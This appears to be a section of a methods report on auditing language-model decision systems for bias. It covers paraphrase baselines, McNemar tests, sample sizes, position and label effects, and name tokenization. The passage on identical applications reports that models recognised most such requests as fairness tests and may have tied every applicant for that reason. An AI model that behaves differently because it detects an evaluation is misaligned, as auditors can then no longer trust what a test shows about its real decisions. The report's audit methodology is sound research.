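A model might approve a borderline application on 50% of runs in one version and 60% in the other. Two runs of the first version disagree 50% of the time and two runs of the second 48% of the time, so the average floor is 49%. A run of one version disagrees with a run of the other 50% of the time ($0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6$). A detail that lowers the applicant's chance of approval by ten percentage points therefore raises the flip rate only one point above the floor.

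The detail may therefore have an effect even if the flip rate is no higher than the floor. The net shift is a better measure of a small, consistent effect because it grows in proportion to $\delta$. In this example, it would be ten points.

The floor is also an estimate, and it needs more than two runs. In *Exact on Paper* (2026), a study of how server settings change models' answers, researchers started the same system three times. The answers differed on 0.74% to 1.83% of the questions, depending on which two runs they compared. They recommend at least three runs. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, reduced the problem by running both versions of a case with the same seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices.

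### Why an edit never changes only one thing

Repeat runs deal with chance, but not with the effect of the particular words used to express a detail. Changing "he" to "she" throughout a medical history changes the patient's gender, but it also changes how common each sentence is in the model's training text and which words the model would predict next. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call such an edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference, because it changes the wording along with the intended detail.

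*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a name can suggest ancestry, class and other cultural associations at once. If a tester uses only one name for each group, they can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the group or from the particular names. Using several names per group reduces the effect of any one name, but it doesn't remove an association that all the names share.

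Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of wording matters in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They gave three models requests for medical, salary and legal advice, and indicated the user's race through a first name, an explicit label, a history of earlier conversations, or dialect. For each request, they recorded how much the cue changed the answer, then checked whether different cues for the same race changed the same answers.

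Three lists of names gave almost identical results, with a correlation of about 0.99. Results from names and explicit labels correlated less closely, at 0.84, and results from dialect correlated with those from the other cues at only about 0.49. Black and white users whose race was indicated by the same kind of cue received more similar answers (0.98) than users of the same race indicated by different kinds (0.66). In some tasks, even the direction of the racial gap depended on the cue. A test that uses only names therefore supports conclusions only about names, and an auditor who wants to draw broader conclusions has to test several cues.

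### The paraphrase baseline

Yang and colleagues propose comparing the edit being tested with a paraphrase, which also should not affect the decision. They liken the paraphrase to a placebo. If paraphrasing changes as many decisions as swapping the patient's gender, those changes are not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

Their first demonstration used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, excluding those in which gender was clinically relevant. They swapped every gendered word and counted how often the answer changed. For the baseline, another model reworded one sentence of each question, changing about the same share of the tokens as the swap did.

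| Model | Gender swapped | Reworded | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the gender swap had no more effect than the rewording. The smaller model's 14.9% flip rate is less alarming when compared with the second column. For the larger model, the gender swap did change more answers than the rewording, but only by 1.4 percentage points.

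The rewording has to change as much of the text as the edit does. Yang and colleagues reworded 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% of the tokens in a set of patient histories and asked a model about treatment. From 5% to 60% rewording, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on one question and from 5% to 13% on another. If a tester compares a complete rewrite with a baseline that changes one word, the rewrite will seem to have a special effect even if the model is only responding to the amount of change. To match the amounts, the researchers compute the share of tokens that the edit changes in each case, then ask a model for paraphrases until one comes within half a percentage point of that share.

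Some baselines take less work. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) used 300 pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, such as "substantial" for "significant," and found that about 5% of decisions flipped. They also replaced random words in the same part of the text with others of equal length, twenty times per case. But a random replacement can damage the meaning, and a single rate of 5% may be too low for long edits and too high for short ones. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, proposed a formal test for yes-or-no answers that counts a difference only if it is larger than what a set of equivalent rewordings produces.

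If harmless rewording changes the answer for 14% of patients, the model's decisions are arbitrary in the sense used in this report. The baseline shows that the gender swap adds little to this problem. An auditor should report the baseline's flip rate as a finding.

### MedPerturb and its reanalysis

The baseline matters most when it changes a published study's conclusion. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) built *The MedPerturb Dataset* to test whether nonclinical changes affect the treatment that models and clinicians recommend. For the part on gender and style, they had a model write four edited versions of each of 100 patient histories. One swapped the patient's gender, one removed it, one made the patient sound unsure by adding words like "maybe," and one added colorful language such as "wow" and "really." Four models and a panel of 36 medical students answered three questions about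 each case: whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, and needed resources such as a test or a referral.

The researchers concluded that gender and style influenced the models more than they influenced the humans, because mutual information was higher for the humans on nearly every comparison. Mutual information measures how well the answer to the original version predicts the answer to the edited one.

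Mutual information can be zero even when a model never changes its answer. If the model answers "yes" to every version of every case, there is no variation to predict. The researchers report that the models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended resources, so some of the gap between models and humans may come from these lopsided answers.

Yang and colleagues repeated the gender and style tests on two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and added paraphrases that changed the text as much as the edits did. Four edits, three questions, five measures and two models make 120 tests. After correction for the number of tests, only five showed a larger effect than paraphrasing. All five involved colorful language and the smaller model, and neither gender edit exceeded paraphrasing on any question. On the question of managing at home, colorful language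 flipped 17 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did.

The test could detect a strong effect. As a positive control, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger. Making the patient one year older, which should not affect the answer, had almost no effect.

Comparing the edits only with repeat runs would have led to a different conclusion. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than running the same text again did. In 12 of those 14, the edit's effect did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. The two analyses used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole difference between their results.

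The paraphrases matched the edits less closely for style than for gender. Style edits typically changed more than half the tokens, and sometimes changed several times as many tokens as the original contained, which a paraphrase cannot easily match. Among edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases came within the intended half point, and the rest changed too little. This makes the result for colorful style somewhat less certain. The failure to find an effect of gender is more reliable, since 98% of the gender paraphrases matched.

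The reanalysis weakens the claim that these models are specifically sensitive to gender and hesitant language. It does not show that the models are as consistent as the medical students, because nobody gave the students the paraphrases. A model that changes its answer after any rewording could still be less consistent than a clinician.

### Shifts too small to flip a decision

A flip rate counts only changes in the decision. Suppose a system takes the model's most likely answer. If a detail lowers the probability of "approve" from 95% to 85%, the decision stays the same and the flip rate doesn't count the change. If another detail lowers the probability from 52% to 48%, the decision changes and counts as a flip, although the probability fell by only 4 percentage points.

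Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the change in the probabilities themselves. Let $P$ be the model's probabilities for the possible answers to the original version, $Q$ its probabilities for the edited version, and $M$ the average of the two. Then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

where $k$ runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two versions have no answer in common. The drop from 95% to 85% gives about 0.021, and the drop from 52% to 48% gives about 0.001.

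Every case contributes to the divergence, including the many in which no decision flips, so this measure can detect smaller effects with the same number of cases. To use it with a baseline, the tester computes the divergence for both the edit and the paraphrase in each case, then tests whether the edit's divergence is larger on average. Yang and colleagues compared the measures by simulating effects of known size. Divergence reliably detected moderate effects in most conditions, while the flip rate seldom detected them more often than it raised false alarms.

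To calculate divergence, the tester needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Without them, the tester can run each version many times and compare the answers. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a method that needs only sampled answers. Divergence also has no sign, so it shows how far the answers moved but not whom the movement favored.

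### Effects with a direction

To detect profiling, an auditor needs a measure that shows the direction of a change. Yang and colleagues used one on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, where they expected to find a real effect. Two Qwen3 models classified the people in 4,472 biographies as professors or nurses. The researchers then swapped the gender in each biography and measured the change in the log-odds of "professor," which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "professor" to the probability of "nurse."

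Making the person female lowered the log-odds by about 0.5 in both models, far more than chance would explain. The effect remained when compared with both the paraphrases and a fixed irrelevant sentence. A drop of 0.5 would take a model from a 50% probability of "professor" to about 38%, but few of the biographies started near 50%. In the larger model, swapping gender flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, so an auditor who looked only at flips might have called the model unbiased. The same drop would flip a much larger share of decisions among borderline job applications.

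Yang and colleagues also reexamined DiscrimEval, a set of decision scenarios about loans, jobs and similar matters that Alex Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023. They had found that Anthropic's Claude 2.0 treated people differently by race, gender and age. Yang and colleagues ran 70 of the scenarios on the two Llama models, comparing a white 60-year-old man with 14 other profiles that each differed from his in one characteristic. For the larger model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a favorable answer by 1.00, enough to move a 50% probability to 73%. But none of the 14 differences exceeded the paraphrase baseline after correction.

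The reanalysis shows that the answers moved no further than they do under rewording, but it leaves open whether they moved in a consistent direction, because the tests compared only the size of the changes. Paraphrases may move answers just as far but up in some scenarios and down in others, in which case they would not explain a consistent gain for one group. In the larger model, all four racial contrasts raised the log-odds, by between 0.69 and 1.00. However, they share a single reference profile, so something peculiar to its wording could explain all four increases. Testing the average signed change, for both the profiles and the paraphrases, would help settle the question.

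### Testing the net shift

McNemar's test is the standard way to test whether a detail shifts yes-or-no decisions in one direction. Medical researchers use it to compare two examinations of the same patients. *Operating with Data* gives an example in which 36 people had both a CT scan and an MRI. The test uses only the pairs with different outcomes. If a detail has no consistent effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way.

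Take an invented example. An auditor has 1,000 loan applications and makes two versions of each, one sent from an iPhone and one from an Android phone. In 938 pairs the decision is the same. In 40 pairs only the iPhone version wins approval, and in 22 only the Android version does. The flip rate is 62 out of 1,000, or 6.2%, and the net shift is 18 out of 1,000, or 1.8 percentage points. With $b$ and $c$ as the numbers of flips in each direction, the test statistic is

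$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(40 - 22)^2}{62} \approx 5.23$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.02. If the phone had no consistent effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 45 such tests. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so this result, taken alone, is significant.

An exact version of the test computes the coin-toss probabilities directly and gives about 0.03 here. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact version needs considerably more pairs than the other versions to detect the same effect. It recommends the formula above or a modified exact version called mid-p.

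Even a significant net shift should be compared with the paraphrase baseline. Suppose the auditor also rewords the 1,000 applications, and 31 decisions flip one way and 29 the other. The flip rates are nearly the same, at 6.2% for the phone and 6.0% for the rewording, but the net shifts are 1.8 and 0.2 points. Comparing flip rates alone would suggest that the phone was harmless, while the net shifts suggest that the model may favor iPhone owners. Rewording can also shift decisions in one direction. If the paraphrases are more polished than the originals and the model favors polished writing, the auditor should subtract that shift before attributing the rest to the phone.

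### Testing many details

Auditors usually test more than one detail. If 20 details have no effect and the auditor runs an independent test of each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one will look significant is 64% ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives $0.05 / 20 = 0.0025$ for 20 details.

The phone's p-value of 0.02 does not pass that threshold. With 62 flips, passing would take a split of at least 43 to 19. The auditor should count every test run, including those on other models and other decisions, because dropping tests with uninteresting results afterward makes the threshold too lenient.

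Bonferroni is strict, especially when the tests overlap, as five measures of the same answers do. Young and Matthews, and Vohra and Ravikiran, used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass. That suits a first screening of many details, while Bonferroni is more appropriate when even one false alarm would do serious harm. With either method, a detail that narrowly misses the threshold, like the phone, is worth testing again on new cases. If it is the only detail in that test, the ordinary 5% threshold applies.

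### How many pairs a test needs

An auditor can calculate the number of pairs before starting. Let $f$ be the expected flip rate and $d$ the net shift to detect, both as proportions. The number of pairs is

$$n = \frac{\left(z_1\sqrt{f} + z_2\sqrt{f - d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

Here $z_1$ depends on the threshold and is 1.96 for a 5% threshold. Similarly, $z_2$ depends on the power, the chance of detecting a real shift, and is 0.84 for 80% power. For a one-point shift at a 6% flip rate, $f = 0.06$ and $d = 0.01$, so $n$ is about 4,700. The free program G*Power does the same kind of calculation, and *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains what to enter.

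The table gives approximate numbers of pairs for 80% power. The columns for 20 details use the threshold of 0.0025.

| Net shift | 6% flip rate, one detail | 6% flip rate, 20 details | 15% flip rate, one detail | 15% flip rate, 20 details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4,700 | 9,000 | 11,800 | 22,400 |
| 2 points | 1,200 | 2,200 | 2,900 | 5,600 |
| 5 points | 190 | 360 | 470 | 890 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many pairs. A noisier system also takes more pairs, which is a practical reason to measure the noise floor first. The invented phone test used too few pairs. Reliably detecting its shift of 1.8 points at a 6.2% flip rate takes about 1,500 pairs, even without a correction.

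These figures assume that every pair comes from a different case. If the auditor makes five pairs from each application by using five different names, the results for one application will tend to agree and the five pairs will carry less information than five separate applications. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), an experiment on human employers, handled several résumés sent to the same vacancy by multiplying the sample size by

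$$1 + (k - 1) \times \mathrm{ICC}$$

where $k$ is the number of results per group and ICC is the correlation between them. With five pairs per application and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 2.2, and 4,700 pairs become about 10,300.

A very large test has the opposite problem, since it can detect a shift too small to matter. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), one edit raised candidates' scores by an average of 0.0074. The shift was statistically significant, but the researchers judged its size separately and found it well below 0.02, the threshold they had set for practical importance. Such a threshold is convincing only if the auditor sets it in advance.

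### When the test finds nothing

A p-value above the threshold does not show that the detail has no effect. In the phone example, the 95% confidence interval for the net shift runs from about 0.3 to 3.3 points. Correcting for 20 details widens it to between −0.6 and 4.2. The data are compatible with no effect, and also with a system that approves four fewer applications in every hundred when the applicant uses Android.

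The paraphrase baseline is another reason for caution, because no rewording is guaranteed to keep the meaning. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the paraphrase changes a "somewhat" intense ache to a "fairly" intense one, which a doctor might reasonably take a little more seriously. When paraphrases alter the meaning, they cause legitimate changes in the answers. This raises the baseline, so the detail under test has to change more answers to exceed it. Reading a sample of the paraphrases, as well as the edits, reduces this risk.

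To conclude that an effect is negligible, an auditor needs an equivalence test, which means naming the largest acceptable effect and then showing that the data rule out anything bigger. Vohra and Ravikiran took their limit for rankings from an earlier study of charity applications, in which the largest penalty for a minority group was 0.067 places. After adding 12,000 more candidate positions to their hiring test, they could rule out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 places. They could rule out only penalties above 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in medical triage, so a penalty of 0.067 places remained possible in both.

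Young and Matthews report their results on pain treatment in the same way. In the larger of their two studies, they compared patients of different races and sexes across 24 model setups, and none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. They could rule out differences of more than one point on a ten-point scale in ratings of pain severity. In their smaller study, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in the decision to prescribe a strong opioid.

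## Testing order, names and device details

Order is the easiest incidental attribute to test because the auditor can rearrange the files without risk of changing a relevant fact. A candidate's place in a list carries no information about merit unless someone sorted the list by merit.

The auditor should first find out how the software orders candidates, which may be by arrival time, surname or score at an earlier stage. If it uses an earlier score, a high place is evidence of merit, so the test should use shuffled lists. If the system judges each application in a separate request, there is no order to test.

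### Running every comparison in both orders

Suppose a system reads two resumes and names the better candidate. An auditor prepares 100 pairs, each with one resume that is clearly stronger, and submits every pair twice, swapping the order. These are invented results:

| Winner when the stronger resume is first | Winner when the stronger resume is second | Pairs | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
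| Stronger | Stronger | 50 | The candidate |
| Weaker | Weaker | 10 | The candidate |
| Stronger | Weaker | 10 | First place |
| Weaker | Stronger | 30 | Second place |

The stronger resume wins 60 times when it comes first (50 + 10) and 80 times when it comes second (50 + 30). An auditor who tested only one order would have reported an accuracy of 60% or 80% and missed that the order determined the winner in 40 pairs.

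The flip rate is therefore 40%. The net shift is 20 percentage points in favor of second place, since 30 pairs flipped toward it and 10 toward first place. McNemar's test applies here too, and its statistic is $(30 - 10)^2 / 40 = 10$, for a p-value of about 0.002.

Some of these flips may belong to the noise floor. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, correct for this by also sending each comparison again in its original order:

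$$\text{excess} = \text{flip rate after swapping} - \text{flip rate after repeating}$$

If 6% of the choices change when the test is repeated, the excess in the example is 34 percentage points. The net shift doesn't have to be corrected this way, because random changes cancel out on average.

### Ties and overridden preferences

In the 40 pairs that position decided, the model may have rated the two candidates equally, with position breaking the tie. Or it may have rated one higher, with position outweighing the difference. The second case is more worrying for an employer, because the system then turns down the candidate it would otherwise have chosen.

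Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, distinguish the two by raising the temperature and asking many times in both orders. In their made-up example, a model values option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, and whichever comes first gains 0.2. At temperature zero the first option always wins, so the model seems to have no preference. If a higher temperature adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's value, B wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. B's average across the two orders is 62.5%, which shows that the model prefers B.

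They call a preference *robust* if the same option wins in both orders at temperature zero. If the winner changes with the order, the preference is *fragile* when one option wins more than half the time at the higher temperature, and the model is *indifferent* when the two options win equally often at that temperature.

Their experiments used three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. One task was to choose a paint color for a child's room, which avoids the social associations of a resume. At temperature zero, position almost always determined the choice. At the higher temperature, eight of the twelve combinations of model and color quality showed a preference. Resumes gave similar results, and in one case the model was 1.5 times as likely to choose one resume as the other. These preferences indicate that position was not just breaking ties.

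### Which place has the advantage

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested order as part of a broader study of resume screening. The researchers started with 14 jobs in India, including backend engineer and orthopedic surgeon. For each job, a model wrote a resume that showed exactly the required qualifications. The researchers then made weaker versions by removing up to three of these qualifications, and stronger ones by adding up to three that the employer would prefer but not require. This gave 15 versions per job, or 210 resumes in total. Experts agreed with the intended ranking in about 80% of 186 judgments, so the difference was not always obvious to them.

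MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B judged the resumes. The researchers asked for judgments in six formats: a yes-or-no shortlisting decision, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two resumes, and a ranking of four.

All four models chose the stronger of two resumes more often when it came second. With four resumes, the closer the strongest was to the bottom, the more likely they were to choose it.

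The size of the effect is less clear. According to the text, Nemotron chose the stronger resume "58% more" often when it was listed second, and DeepSeek "45% more," but these could be relative increases or percentage points. If a resume won 40% of its comparisons when listed first, a 58% relative increase would raise that to 63%, while an increase of 58 percentage points would raise it to 98%.

For these two models, the stronger resume won less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker resume won more often than the stronger one in that order. But the models could also declare a tie, so the conclusion depends on the share of ties. If the stronger resume won 45% of comparisons, tied 20% and lost 35%, it would still have won more often than the weaker one.

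Other studies found an advantage for the candidate listed first. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026), 22 models chose between two resumes for jobs in 70 professions, and most favored the one listed first. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), 20 models made choices such as which applicant should get a mortgage or which patient should get an organ. When the choice benefited the person, the models chose the first-listed candidate 57.2% of the time, so being listed first instead of second raised a candidate's chance by 14.4 percentage points.

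In the same experiment, the models chose women over men 56.4% of the time, a gap of 12.8 points. An audit that compared only men and women would have missed an order effect at least as large. When the models had to choose someone for a layoff, an eviction or another bad outcome, the order effect was much weaker or absent. An auditor should therefore test the models with the same question that is used in the real system.

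Yin and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the conflicting results. The models they tested favored the first of two strong resumes and the second of two weak ones. Llama 3 8B favored the first resume at the top two of four quality levels, and GPT-4o-mini did so only at the highest. Many of the resumes in Roy and colleagues' study lacked a required qualification, so the models in that study may have treated them as weak. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies also used different models and instructions.

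If a deployed system shows this pattern, a test with only strong resumes would miss part of the problem. In a mixed pool, the two advantages could cancel out, so the auditor should report results separately for strong and weak candidates.

Vohra and Ravikiran measured a much smaller effect in five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model ranked four applications for jobs, loans or medical care. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 places on average (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18), equivalent to moving up one place in one of every nine rankings. The effect of being listed first was 0.094 standard deviations and the largest demographic effect was 0.049, but the researchers could not establish from their data which effect was truly larger. They planned this check in advance but did not correct it for the number of tests they ran.

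### Identical files and ties

Vohra and Ravikiran's study also shows what can go wrong when an auditor compares otherwise identical files. In one condition, the four applications differed only in the applicants' names, and the models, which were allowed to give equal ranks, tied all four applicants every time.

The ties between files that differed by race do not prove that the models ignored race, because the models also tied every set in which only a hobby or a neighborhood differed. When the researchers asked what such requests were for, the models described 89% of them as tests of fairness or bias, whether the files differed by race or by hobby. The models may have tied the files because they recognized a test, or simply because they read the same text four times. The ties also do not show how the models treat names when candidates differ in quality.

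Forbidding ties would not help, because a model forced to rank four identical applications would choose arbitrarily, and Vohra and Ravikiran expected only position to influence that choice consistently. They instead used applications of different quality and rotated the names among them, so that each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. With this design, the models never tied all four applications.

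### Models that return only a choice

Some newer systems, called *typed decision models*, take a question with a fixed set of options and return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. They are fast and cheap to run, which makes them attractive for sorting large numbers of cases.

Lukassen and colleagues had eight of them choose the better of two AI-written answers. All eight changed some choices when the answers swapped places. The excess was 8 per 100 comparisons for TypeSafe's Jev and 24 for Together AI's Tev1, the highest of the eight. On the same comparisons, the excess was 37 and 21 for two ordinary language models from 2024 and at most 6 for five from 2026. Every model had been told to ignore the order, but that alone did not remove the effect.

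These figures may not carry over to hiring, because judging two careers is different from judging two answers to a math problem. But they show that progress in ordinary language models does not guarantee reliable decision models, even when those are built on the newer language models. Perplexity's Decider and Cloudflare's Clef both derive from one of the 2026 models in the comparison, and both still had the position bias.

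The decision models' lower-probability choices were also more likely to flip. Across most of the irrelevant changes in the study, 30% of choices made with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those made with a probability above 0.9. An auditor can therefore use the probabilities to find vulnerable cases before changing any inputs.

### Longer lists

Ten candidates can appear in more than 3.6 million orders, so an auditor cannot try them all. A *Latin square* uses as many orders as there are candidates and puts each candidate in each place exactly once. For four candidates, the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC form a Latin square. Testing only a list and its reverse would miss a preference for the middle, which Yin and colleagues found when GPT-4o-mini chose among three resumes.

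In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) used Latin squares to test ten decision models on quiz questions, customer requests and web tasks. They compared each model's average accuracy with the share of questions it answered correctly in every order tested. For OpenAI's Decisions API, that share was 97.8% of average accuracy when it sorted requests into 4 categories, but 44.2% when it sorted them into 151.

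Part of this drop may come from the measure itself. A Latin square for 4 options has 4 orders, while one for 151 options has 151, so a model has many more chances to fail. By this measure, a model that made independent errors in 0.5% of cases, whatever the number of options, would keep 98.5% of its accuracy with 4 options and 47% with 151.

The pairwise flip rate, which Liu and colleagues also define, is better for comparing lists of different lengths. It is the share of pairs of orders that lead to different answers, and it does not rise just because the auditor tries more orders.

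### Candidate labels

Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, point out that a model given several resumes cannot repeat a whole resume as its answer, so it has to use a label such as a letter. The model may then favor a resume because of its label, as well as its position in the prompt.

An earlier study, *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), tested all six orders of three candidates on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one order, GPT-4 almost never chose a certain candidate for a nursing job, although the researchers had aimed for it to choose that candidate half the time. The researchers called the effect "order/identifier bias," which leaves open whether the candidate's position or label caused it.

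Rozado's hiring study shows how a label can distort an audit. To hide gender, he replaced the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B." Several models slightly favored Candidate A, which would have looked like a preference for men. When he gave each label to men and women equally often, the models chose men and women at the same rate.

An auditor can separate the effect of position from the effect of the label by submitting each pair of candidates four times, once for each combination of order and label assignment. Averaging over the labels gives the effect of position, and averaging over the orders gives the effect of the label. If the system always labels the first candidate A, both effects influence an applicant's result together, but the developer still needs to know which one to fix.

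### Separating the properties of a name

A test can reorder text without changing any words, but changing a name always changes more than one thing. Replacing "Emily" with "Emilee" changes the spelling and makes the name rarer. It may also change the tokens, the pieces into which a program called a *tokenizer* splits text before the model processes it. The tokenizer may keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee."

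An auditor who wants to know which property matters needs several kinds of pairs:

| Property | Names to compare | What to hold constant |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic signal | Names associated with different groups | Rarity, length, number of tokens |
| Rarity | A common and a rare name from one group | Length, number of tokens |
| Number of tokens | A name kept whole and one that is split, from one group | Rarity, length |
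| Spelling | Two spellings of one name | Group; rarity and tokens usually change too |

Spelling is the hardest to isolate. An auditor can compare the effect of replacing "Emily" with "Emilee" to the effect of swapping two conventionally spelled names that differ just as much in rarity and number of tokens. A difference between these effects is better evidence that spelling matters than the "Emily" and "Emilee" result alone. The auditor should count tokens with the tokenizer of the system under test, because tokenizers split names differently.

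*Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) put 686 first names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the name should not affect the answer. For each name, it recorded which words in the wrong answers tended to mislead BERT, a language model from 2018. These patterns differed between racial groups among names with the same number of tokens, and by number of tokens among names from the same group, so neither property explained all of the differences. The results were weaker for two other models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and none of the questions involved a decision about a person.

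### Half a million first names

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, ran 497,583 first names from Florida's voter records through 12 tokenizers used by language models. Only 4,052 names were a single token in all 12, and another 19,043 were a single token in at least one.

Among 7,469 fairly common names with a clear demographic association, 49.8% of the men's names stayed whole in at least one tokenizer, compared with 25.7% of the women's. The share was 47.2% for names associated with white people, 46.4% for Asian people and 17.6% for Black people. It was highest for white men's names, at 64.8%, and lowest for Black women's, at 12.1%.

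Common names are more likely to be single tokens, and long names are less likely. Even after controlling for frequency and length, the odds of being a single token were 0.42 times as high for names associated with Black people as for names associated with white people. The number of tokens in a name is therefore a proxy for race and gender. An audit that compares typical white and Black names will usually also be comparing names with different numbers of tokens.

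Unequal tokenization alone does not show that decisions are unequal. Nayeem and Rafiei looked for an intermediate effect inside three models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B). They paired single-token names with names of two or three tokens, matching them on race, gender, frequency and length, among other things. They then measured the probability of adjectives such as "excellent" and "lacking" partway through the models' processing. In a hiring prompt, the favorable adjectives' share of the probability was about 2.3 percentage points higher when the name was a single token.

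This was an average over quite different models. The gaps were largest in Qwen and very small in Llama. In Ministral, single-token names did worse in the lending prompt. The average hiring gap also reversed by the time the models produced their output, so anyone predicting the answer from the earlier measurement alone would have got the direction wrong.

The researchers also altered the models' internal activity at the name, pushing it toward or away from the quality in question. This changed a later choice between two options in nearly all cases. The result shows that such a difference can affect a choice, but not that the ordinary difference between two names is large enough to do so. Nayeem and Rafiei do not claim that tokenization is the cause, since names more common in the training data may be both more likely to be single tokens and better represented in the model.

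To show an effect on decisions, a paired test would need to use the same matched names and have a model actually shortlist people or approve loans. Vohra and Ravikiran's results suggest that the effect of common names may be tiny in recent models. Across their 40 pairs of names, results varied with a standard deviation of only 0.004, on a scale where 1 is the normal spread of the outcomes. But they chose names that clearly signal race and gender, so the result is weak evidence about rare names or unusual spellings.

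### Surnames that scored 55 and 78

Roy and colleagues tested surnames that indicate caste. They used India's 2011 caste census to find surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the constitution protects, and compared them with other surnames. They made 80 versions of each resume, with different names. The type of surname had no statistically significant effect on scores or shortlisting in any of the four models.

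However, some individual scores were far apart. In each example below, the two resumes differed only in surname and lacked some required qualifications. The last column gives the score that best separated the model's acceptances from its rejections across the study.

| Model and job | Surname associated with a protected group | Other surname | Shortlisting cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, IT | Pooja Nadar, 55 | Pooja Duraisamy, 78 | 73 |
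| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, orthopedic surgeon | Rahul Damor, 30 | Rahul Tiwari, 70 | 73 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, senior legal | Sneha Yadav, 78 | Sneha Jha, 55 | 56 |

With the full set of required qualifications, the two names in each row had received the same score.

These examples do not show that the surnames caused the differences. The researchers picked them after seeing the results, and 80 versions of one resume allow 3,160 comparisons. Suppose the surname had no effect and chance gave the scores a standard deviation of 4.7 points. The highest and lowest of 80 scores would then typically differ by about 23 points, which is the gap between Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy. The names compared in each example share a first name, which leaves fewer pairs to choose from, but the researchers could also choose among 14 jobs, four models and several versions of each resume. The protected surname did better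 in one of the three examples, which is also consistent with chance.

Roy and colleagues do not report how much a score changes when the same resume is scored again, so we can't tell whether the gaps in the three examples exceed noise. An auditor could find out by scoring each version 20 more times and leaving out the original scores. If the 23-point gap came from noise, it should mostly disappear. If it persists, the auditor should try both surnames on new resumes for the same job to see whether the effect comes from the name itself or from an odd combination of name and text.

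A gap between surnames that persisted would matter even if caste had no effect on average, because people with the disfavored surname would score lower every time they applied. Yin and colleagues found a hint of such gaps between names in older models. Claude 3 Haiku chose certain names much more often than others, while GPT-4o-mini spread its choices fairly evenly.

The consequences also depend on the cutoff. The first example would probably change a shortlisting decision, and the third would do so by a single point. The DeepSeek scores are 40 points apart, but both are below the cutoff, so neither Rahul would be shortlisted. An employer that ranked applicants by score would still treat them very differently.

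Roy and colleagues also tested 400 first names associated with five racial and ethnic groups in the United States. After correction, 29 comparisons between groups were significant, all of them in Nemotron. For one surgeon's resume, the model gave a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Both scores are well above its cutoff of 56, so an audit of yes-or-no decisions would probably not have detected the difference.

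Yes-or-no decisions also missed changes that should have mattered. The next table gives the number of jobs, out of 14, in which the model's average judgment fell after the resume lost three required qualifications:

| Model | Yes or no | Grade from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 |

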